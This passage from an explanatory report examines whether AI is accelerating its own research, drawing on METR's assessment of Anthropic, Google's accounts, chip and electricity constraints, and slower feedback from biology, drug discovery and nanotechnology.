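A good reply to this argument is that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. If a typical training run needs half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many. Experiments then grow along with AI labour, and neither limits the other. This works if small experiments remain informative. If every larger model needs larger tests, the savings go into the size of the experiments instead of their number. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the things nobody has measured well.

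Some evidence suggests that the gains from better algorithms depend on model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, in which better algorithms raised efficiency by about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest. If the best algorithms help only very large models, research on a fixed stock of chips will eventually stop producing more capable AI. But researchers may have favoured such algorithms because they knew more chips were coming, and with a fixed supply they might have found different ones.

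Another reply, from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, is that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. If people still have to do 10 percent of the work and can't do it any faster, research can speed up at most tenfold, however fast the AI is. If the human share falls to 5 percent, the limit rises to twentyfold, and if the share halves every year, the limit doubles every year. The reply is sound, but it makes the argument depend on the pace of automation instead of the returns to research, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

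AI may also help with only some parts of the technology. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose computing costs come from two necessary processes. If each accounts for half the cost and AI improves only one, total efficiency can at most double, even if that process becomes free. Growth would be rapid for a while and then stall. They think this is likely, because AI will be better at some parts of training than at others. However much AI helps, an algorithm already at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can double its efficiency only once more.

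#### Too many researchers at once

Even with unlimited chips, a larger workforce has to divide up the work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would. Standard models allow for some duplication, but they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. Trammell thinks that today's tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try changes and learn from the results before making more.

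AI research also depends on steps that must happen in order. Each training run is a sequence of such steps, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers can't avoid the sequence by testing every possible setting of a model's parameters at once, because a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

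Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise the ceiling. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes:

- The ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the usual models hold.
- It rises somewhat more slowly, and growth still explodes, but later.
- It rises only fast enough for exponential growth, so automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

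AIs doing research have advantages over people. They can start with identical knowledge and share their notes instantly, which could bring a large but one-time improvement in coordination. They could also become more intelligent, and one brilliant researcher doesn't have to divide up the work as a thousand ordinary ones would. But copies of the same model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

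*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) raises a similar concern, using a model in which researchers combine existing ideas. AI makes ideas easier to combine and increases the number of research teams, but the teams choose ideas that are closer together. In one simulation, automation beyond a certain level slows the growth of knowledge because the loss of distant combinations outweighs the gains. The simulation uses assumed equations rather than data, so it shows only that more AI research does not necessarily speed up progress.

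### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for the algorithm loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. Doubling effective compute raises the score by about 4.5 points. They assumed returns to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For growth to accelerate, a 4.5-point gain must more than double research effort, which means an increase of more than about 15 percent per point.

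The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points above the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. When the older model appeared, studies had found no clear speed-up from using AI. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, but was getting stronger.

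That conclusion depends on the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. With effort still tripling, the tenfold estimate would raise returns to 2.1 and lower the requirement to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent gain. But if AI had only doubled the staff's productivity, the gain would be about 4 percent per point, too little even for the lower requirement. The recent gain could also be much higher than the average over 16 points, since a model that can finish whole research tasks may help far more than one that suggests lines of code.

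Better data could narrow the range. AI companies publish little of their data on spending on staff, experiments and AI labour. One attempt to infer from prices how well labour can replace computing for experiments was inconclusive. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for the same length of time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. This would show where the ceiling is now, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling can rise. Measurements would need to be repeated over time, because the loop can strengthen as AI takes over more tasks and weaken as other inputs run short.

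### Acceleration that stays inside AI research

A loop could pass the threshold without causing a spike in technology as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter for the rest of the economy. The loop can run if only the narrow ones improve. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so it could become extremely good at making AI more efficient while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited effective compute might not help current kinds of AI with tasks that have no clear way to score the results.

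Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would fall short of Broderick's Spike, but they see a way it could lead to a broad one. An AI that was good only at improving algorithms might discover one that learns from far fewer examples. That would help most in fields where data are scarce and experiments are slow.

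## AI, chips and electricity in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and the main reason was probably AI itself. This is the central estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The assessment is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research as a whole, not just individual tasks. The links through hardware are weaker or slower. AI has made small, measurable improvements to chips and the code that runs on them, while shortages of memory, chip packaging and grid connections limit the supply of new computing power.

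### Faster tasks

A company can finish many tasks faster without making much faster progress, because the remaining steps take as long as before. Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of a researcher's week. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher would get through only about 1.4 times as much work.

For this reason, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research. By mid-2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, according to Tom's Hardware. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the eightfold figure as almost certainly overstating the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. At Google, AI generated 75 percent of new code in April 2026, up from 25 percent in 2024, according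 to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also said that engineers had completed one complex code migration six times faster than they could have a year before.

Tests of single skills show even larger gains. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of AI training code run faster. A model from May 2025 roughly tripled the code's speed, and one from April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast, Tom's Hardware reported. Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose from 26 to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. But a 52-fold gain on a test doesn't make training 52 times cheaper, because engineers have probably already removed much of the waste from a company's real training code, and training time also depends on the chips.

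Controlled trials give much smaller numbers, although they are older. METR (2026) compared how long open-source programmers took over tasks with and without AI.

| Trial | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later trial, some of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

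Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. Both probably understate how much AI helps, because the trial lost some of the programmers and tasks that AI helps most. Someone who relies heavily on AI has little reason to join an experiment that takes it away for half the work. Asking programmers how much AI helps them is also unreliable, since those in the early trial believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down.

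Nobody has run a trial comparing the same researchers at a leading AI company with and without the models of late 2026. The Decoder notes that such an experiment would be hard to organise but extremely informative.

#### Choosing experiments

AI research has always been limited by more than writing code. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running with scarce computing power, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal* with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so coding skill could not explain differences in the results. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

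Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as those best attempts. This would loosen the limit that scarce computing puts on AI research. In the earlier example, where unlimited AI labour could at most double research effort, learning 2.3 times as much from the same computing would raise the maximum increase from doubling to 4.6 times.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The trend covers less than a year and only eight tasks. It can't continue for long, because even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments. It is also uncertain whether the advantage carries over to the largest training runs, where one poor choice can waste months of computing.

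### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Anthropic's public record in the spring of 2026 did not establish whether AI progress was accelerating. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration might have started but it was too early to tell. The strongest sign was the Mythos model, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

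For the November assessment, the evaluators did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records of test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

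The evaluators found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi quotes these findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and points out that the unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The public models alone would still have allowed that argument. The evaluators were also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which removes Todd's alternative explanation.

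The size of the acceleration is less certain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Allowing for such problems, the evaluators settled on a factor of about two and said they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

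The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade automatically (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Progress on messier work may have sped up less. If so, the acceleration would be the narrow kind that Cunningham and colleagues thought more likely in the near term.

#### How much of it is due to AI

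METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. AI's share was smaller at first, because other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The guess rests partly on interviews and staff surveys, which give much higher figures for individual productivity. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures could be right if AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, since the whole would then go twice as fast. Employees may also have overestimated how much AI helped them, as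 the programmers in the early trial did.

Researchers had argued about smaller claims for months. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, for this to be true, the company would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings. The post considers such a large gain very unlikely.

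Kwa (2026) took the other side, arguing that, given the eightfold rise in code, standard economic models all imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that a line of code is as good as it used to be and that AI doesn't use more lines to do the same thing. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion. The assumption about length seems the weaker of the two, because anyone can get more lines from AI with almost no effort.

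Most of the speed-up in these estimates came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, although the evaluators saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the evaluators' conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

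#### Bottlenecks and redactions

The evaluators looked for anything that might stop progress in the following twelve months, including shortages of data, new algorithms, and computing power for training or experiments, and found no significant bottleneck. This is only moderate evidence against the view that experiments will soon cancel the benefit of AI researchers, because the evaluators were not confident in their picture of the bottlenecks, which had changed several times as they saw more data.

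Outsiders can't check this part of the work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made the assessment harder to verify. The findings may still be right, but the public's main evidence is the benchmark trend.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July, but agrees with the company that the models posed little risk of catastrophe.

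### Google's two accounts

Google reached a different conclusion about its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI had automated some parts of the work while people remained involved.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. It also reported that Google's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and more investment in the organisation. The 88 percent figure does not measure how much work people did, because approving a plan in a minute and spending a week on the code both count as involvement. The index's steady rise is better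 evidence about the speed of research.

In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict this when he told the *Financial Times* that AI models were helping to build their successors, and that this help was driving the recent leap in capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also credited this help for the faster pace of releases (Acento, *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*).

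He gave no details of the method. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also attributed much of the improvement to investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, and insisted there had been no sudden change. Pichai had been more cautious in October. In Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, he described agents working alongside researchers in various parts of model development, but said Google was "pretty far from the end state" of AI that improves itself.

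The two accounts may cover different periods. Google released its Neon model in November, after the safety report, and Kavukcuoglu was describing all four Gemini 4 models. More frequent releases also don't require faster progress, since a company can divide the same annual improvement among more products.

Both accounts could be true of the same period. Keeping chips improving at the constant rate of Moore's law came to require 18 times as many researchers. If AI research has also become harder, Google might have slowed down without AI's help. AI could then be responsible for a large part of each new model's improvement while the overall pace stays the same. A real feedback loop with a strength below the threshold would look like this.

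It is harder to explain why Anthropic accelerated and Google did not. Anthropic may use AI better. The companies also used different indexes, and outsiders estimated Anthropic's pace while Google assessed its own. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers lies between the two.

### AI in chip design

AI can make existing chips do more and improve the design of new ones. The best-documented example of both is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

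AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's code run 23 percent faster, as Xataka notes. The code was a kernel, a low-level program that performs one type of calculation on a chip. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity.

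These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are tiny compared with doubling the pace of research. Saving engineers' time may matter more. Kernel work that used to take months took AlphaEvolve days, so engineers can try many more improvements.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from a circuit that multiplies matrices in Google's new AI chips. Novikov and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary design software would have caught the same inefficiency later. AI can therefore contribute to chip design, though in this case it did not make the chip better than it would otherwise have been.

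An older claim about chip layout led to a long dispute. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that AI could arrange the parts of a chip in under six hours and match or beat human experts. Google later said that, for one generation of chips, the parts arranged by the system, now called AlphaChip, had about 6 percent shorter wiring than in its engineers' layouts. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that older methods and a commercial tool often did better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped the training on earlier chips that the system relies on and had used too little computing.

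Google's use of the system in several generations of chips is good evidence that it is useful. How much AI adds depends on whether the system beats the best conventional software, which is disputed. A 6 percent improvement in wiring doesn't make a chip 6 percent faster, and finishing a layout in hours instead of weeks saves only a small part of the time needed to design, test and manufacture a chip.

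Google's researchers also used Argon to reduce the resources that some quantum computing programs need, and in one case it beat the best published result by 40 percent within minutes, according to StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon*. This won't speed up AI in the near future, because AI doesn't run on quantum computers.

#### Faster matrix multiplication

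AI systems spend most of their computing on multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), so a better method might seem to speed up the whole loop. The ordinary method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^3 steps, and the best exponent before October 2026 was about 2.37. That month, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes about n^2.25 steps for very large matrices. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, but in November OpenAI added a proof that it is exactly 2.25 and had a computer check the exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

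For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. The new method would be a thousand times faster if both methods had the same constant factor, the number that multiplies n³ or n^2.25 in the count of steps. If its constant were a thousand times larger, it would be no faster at this size. Methods with exponents below 2.4 have existed since the late 1980s, but nobody uses them in practice because their constants are enormous. AI chips also have circuits built for the ordinary method, and they spend much of their time moving numbers to and from memory. The exponent is a major result in mathematics, but it gives no reason to expect faster AI training unless someone finds a version that beats existing code on matrices of practical size.

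### Memory and electricity

At the start of 2026, Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said that shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory (fast memory mounted next to an AI chip) were keeping the AI industry from growing faster. "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow," he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

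Memory was still in short supply in December, when Android Authority reported an estimate by the research firm IDC that supply agreements and committed AI orders took up about half of the available capacity.

AI can ease the shortage a little. According to StartupCafe, a team of Argon agents searched for wasted memory across Google's data centres and freed more than 300 tebibytes, about as much as 300 large servers hold if each has one tebibyte. Total savings are expected to reach up to about 1,000 tebibytes. Finding such savings is much faster than building a new memory factory, but engineers can remove the same waste only once.

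Electricity is a slower constraint. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, which is growth of 16 percent a year. AI facilities would account for about three-quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's report on the outlook, growth is limited by delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit). In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grids can now support, and will not build all of it.

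The research group Epoch AI had been more optimistic in September 2025. @IT's *AI開発は減速しない？* summarises Epoch AI's forecast that power was unlikely to become a bottleneck before 2028, and that companies could solve the problem after that. They could build solar panels with batteries or gas plants off the grid, and spread a training run over several sites.

Epoch AI asked whether AI progress could continue at its existing pace, while the agency described what slows the construction of data centres. Both may be right, because a company can give its largest training run priority while its other projects wait for a grid connection. But a spike requires progress to speed up. If AI research sped up tenfold, memory factories and power lines would still take years to build, and a supply that is adequate at today's pace could quickly become too small.

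More efficient chips loosen the limit that electricity supply places on computing. If computing per unit of electricity improved by 30 percent a year while electricity use grew by 16 percent, total computing would grow by about 50 percent a year. This is fast, but it would remain steady exponential growth unless chips began to improve faster.

### Competition for the same inputs

The memory shortage is an example of progress in one technology harming others. AI servers, phones and computers need memory from the same few manufacturers, and AI companies can outbid the makers of cheap phones. Models of mutual acceleration usually assume that progress in one technology either helps another or has no effect on it.

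IDC expected the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29 percent in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14 percent. Buyers would then spend about 11 percent more in total for fewer phones. The decline would be steepest among the cheapest models, with IDC expecting the number of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Shipments of personal computers were also expected to fall by about 14 percent in 2026.

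The harm could spread beyond phones. If Wright's law holds and costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, making fewer phones slows learning about every part they use. People who can't afford a phone or a computer also can't use AI or help to improve it. For a few years, AI's growth makes some other technologies worse value, but high prices also give memory makers the money and motive to build factories, which may eventually make memory cheaper for everyone.

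AI's commercial success can also slow AI research. Hassabis said that laboratories now had to balance serving customers with training new models, since both need the same chips. More customers bring in money for future chips but take up more of the current ones. When chips are plentiful, that revenue speeds up research quickly, but in a shortage it buys fewer chips, while serving customers still takes up existing ones.

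Investors can also interrupt the flow of money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026. Acento reports that it lost half a trillion dollars in market value in one day in October after investors expressed doubts about the plan.

Companies have also become more secretive. Hassabis told Albergotti that commercial pressure kept laboratories from publishing research they would once have shared, which slowed the exchange of ideas that had helped the field grow. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence because it might speed up others. Each company may therefore speed up while helping the others less. This may partly explain why Anthropic's pace rose more than that of all developers together, although the problems with the index are an equally good explanation.

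### Whether the loop as a whole accelerates

Researchers have measured the speed of individual tasks, the savings from particular programs and the growth of benchmark scores, but they have only inferred how much of that growth is due to AI. They have measured improvements to chip components, but nobody has shown how much sooner AI brings a new generation of chips to market. The shortages are well documented, but researchers have only inferred their effect on the pace of AI research, and the evaluators at Anthropic expected that effect to be small for the next year.

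Nobody has yet shown that the loop as a whole accelerates. In a full cycle through hardware, AI improves a chip, factories produce it in large numbers, and the new chips train an AI that improves the next chip by more. Each cycle takes years, so two years of data can't show whether the cycles are getting shorter.

The software loop is much faster, and Anthropic's growth rate there has risen. Equal steps on the capability index correspond to equal percentage gains in effective compute, so a line that steepens means superexponential growth over that period. But the rate may have risen once and then settled, as it may have done in computing around the Second World War. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles every year, they will bring 14 (2 + 4 + 8), though the first year will look the same in both cases.

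The result also does not give the feedback strength, because that measure assumes constant research effort and Anthropic's computing kept growing throughout the year, though its growth did not speed up. A second assessment in late 2027 would be more informative than the first, because it could show whether the pace was still about twice the old rate or had risen to four times.

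## Biology, nanotechnology and brain technology since Broderick's forecasts

Computing has greatly helped biology and brain research since 2000, but neither has done much to speed up computing. DNA sequencing became about 190,000 times cheaper between 2001 and 2022, while the number of new drugs US regulators approved each year only about doubled. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, a machine that would make products by joining molecules in a chosen order. The largest brain scientists have fully mapped is a fruit fly's. Chip-making is the main field that has clearly both benefited from computing and sped it up.

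### Reading DNA

When scientists announced a first draft of the human genome in June 2000, Francis Collins, head of the public project, expected it to transform medical treatment within perhaps 15 or 20 years. NHGRI, the US government institute that Collins then directed, has published sequencing costs for the years since 2001. The table's figures come from DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, except the 2012 price, which comes from Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023).

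| Period | Cost of one human genome | Average time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to January 2008 | $95 million to $3 million | 15 months |
| January 2008 to 2012 | $3 million to $10,000 | 6 months |
| 2012 to 2022 | $10,000 to $500 | 28 months |

At the pace of Moore's law, the cost of sequencing a genome would have fallen about 1,300-fold over the whole period. The trend broke in January 2008, when the sequencing centres replaced their old machines with ones that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. The cost fell by three-quarters within that year. It then fell more slowly than the pace of Moore's law, as expected on an S-curve. Extending the 2008–2012 trend would have given a forecast of about one cent per genome in 2022.

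Companies' advertised prices have kept falling since then. Ultima Genomics announced a $100 genome in 2022 and now promises one for $60, according to *The $60 genome and the commoditization of NGS* (Vilella, 2026). Its competitor Element Biosciences announced a $100 genome in February 2026, half the price of one from Illumina, the market leader, according to Human Progress' *San Diego Startup Goes Toe to Toe With Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina* (2026). These prices aren't directly comparable with NHGRI's figures, which include labour, overheads and a share of the cost of the machines.

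Computing made the new machines usable. The old ones read 500 to 600 DNA letters at a time, and NHGRI assumes they had to cover each part of the genome six times, which makes roughly 30 million fragments. The most common new machines read about 100 letters at a time and cover each part thirty times, so a computer has to fit together roughly 900 million fragments. Ultima also borrowed from computing by replacing the usual glass surface with a cheaper silicon wafer and using machine learning to turn images into DNA letters.

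A field can spike with help from another field even if it gives no help in return. If the cost of sequencing had fallen at a percentage rate proportional to computing power, the time it took to halve would have shrunk as computers improved. Moore's law gives a 32-fold improvement in computing between 2012 and 2022, which would have cut the halving time from six months to about six days. Instead, the halving time rose to more than two years. Computing was essential to cheap sequencing, but better computers did not make sequencing improve faster and faster.

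Cheap sequencing also doesn't make genetic medicine equally cheap. The Genetic Literacy Project estimates that interpreting a genome and advising the patient costs several thousand dollars. If that work costs $3,000, cutting the price of sequencing from $600 to $100 lowers the total bill by only 14 percent.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In December 1999 IBM announced a five-year, $100 million project to build Blue Gene, a computer that would simulate how proteins fold into their shapes. A Blue Gene machine became the world's fastest computer in 2004, but simulation did not solve the problem of predicting protein shapes.

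In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the protein shapes in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It had learned from around 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades. It also compared related proteins from many species, using databases that cheap sequencing had made possible. DeepMind later published more than 200 million predicted structures. For this work, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer.

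AlphaFold shows several technologies combining to solve a problem, since it needed protein sequences and measured structures as well as better computers. The benefit went mostly to biology. Blue Gene shows that biology can also help computing, by giving engineers a demanding problem and a reason to spend money on it. AlphaFold's predictions have had no comparable effect on computers.

### Why new drugs did not follow

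Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved every nine years, a fall of about a hundredfold. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, and his colleagues called this trend Eroom's law ("Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards). Over the same period, DNA sequencing, chemical screening and other research tools became far better or cheaper.

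Drug approvals have risen, but far less than the tools have improved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved about 23 new drugs a year in 2001–2010 and between 37 and 55 a year in 2021–2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). By 24 November, the total for 2026 had reached 57, just short of the record of 59 set in 2018 (Laafon, 2026, *FDA New Drug List 2026*). These counts leave out vaccines and most cell and gene therapies, where one might expect genomics to matter most. According to the FDA, the 2025 total rises from 46 to 58 if it includes products handled by a separate FDA centre. The cancer researcher Bissan Al-Lazikani estimated that the number of genome sequences was growing about ten times as fast as the number of approved drugs (ESMO Daily Reporter, *Can AI help deliver better medicines to patients?*).

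One likely reason is that researchers became much faster at running tests that don't predict well what will happen in patients. If drugs that cure mice don't cure people, testing a thousand times as many molecules on mice will mostly find drugs that work only in mice. Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that a drop of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and patients' results could cancel out a tenfold or even hundredfold gain in the speed of testing.

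#### What AI has changed so far

AI seems to speed up the first stage of drug discovery. The company Insilico Medicine reports that it took 12 to 18 months on average to find each of 22 drug candidates, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. Heffernan cites this comparison, which is the company's own, in *AI is finding drugs faster*.

Insilico credits AI with finding the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Singh (2026) notes in *AI in drug discovery* that its mid-stage trial had only 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but the trial was designed mainly to test safety. A larger trial, which began recruiting in September 2026 and is due to collect its main results by October 2029, will take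 longer than the time AI saved at the start of the drug's development.

Clinical trial success rates point to the same problem. Early (Phase I) trials mainly test whether a drug is safe and how the body processes it, while Phase II trials begin to test whether it works. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites a study by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 drugs discovered with AI succeeded in Phase I, but only 4 of 10 in Phase II. The Phase II figure is close to the industry's usual rate. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets such results as evidence that AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules but can't yet identify which biological targets will help patients.

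More recent evidence mostly agrees. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a Phase I success rate of 75 percent for AI-enabled drugs at small companies, well above that of similar companies without AI, but finds no difference in Phase II. But PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45 percent of drugs from AI companies advance from Phase II, compared with 29 percent across the industry. The samples are too small to settle the disagreement. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

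Better Phase I results alone can't transform the industry. If the share of drugs passing Phase I rose from half to all, and later success rates stayed the same, the number reaching patients could at most double, and that gain could happen only once. Meanwhile, Roland reports that total development times lengthened in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, partly because trials took longer to recruit patients.

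A few drugs that AI helped to develop have reached the market. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists the approval of lirafugratinib for a bile duct cancer on 23 September 2026. Relay Therapeutics discovered the drug by combining computer models with laboratory experiments. China gave conditional approval to Mprosevir, a COVID-19 treatment that took three and a half years to go from discovery to the end of its trials. According to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, a laboratory method narrowed 49 billion compounds to just over 100, AI narrowed those to nine, and six of the nine worked well in tests. Three and a half years is very fast, but trials for a short infection are much quicker than trials for a chronic disease.

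AI drug discovery has also had failures. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's clinical record, lists a Recursion Pharmaceuticals drug that had limited benefit and a programme that Exscientia stopped after disappointing data from a competitor. Scannell said in Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* that drug research productivity seems to have stopped getting worse but has not obviously improved. He considers the new AI tools very useful, but asks why they should raise productivity when earlier tools, including cheap sequencing, did not.

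Successful drugs could eventually pay for more AI research, but for now the money comes from investors. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a clinical trial, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

### Molecular assemblers

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of the molecular assembler, forecast in 1995 that building one would take about two decades. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on the same designs, expected assemblers by 2020. Both dates have passed, and no general-purpose assembler exists.

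Scientists can do some of what an assembler would need to do. In 1989 researchers at IBM moved 35 xenon atoms one at a time to spell the company's name. In 2012 a team in Australia made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom placed precisely in silicon. Chemists have made molecular machines, including one in 2013 that joined amino acids in a set order, though far more slowly than ribosomes do in living cells. Each method works only for a narrow range of structures.

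Placing atoms one at a time is also slow. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine that placed a million atoms a second would take 1.6 billion years to build one gram. A trillion such machines would take 14 hours. Drexler's early proposals therefore relied on assemblers that could copy themselves, because one machine becomes a trillion after 40 doublings. Their number would grow exponentially if each copy took the same time to make, but nobody has built a self-copying assembler of this kind.

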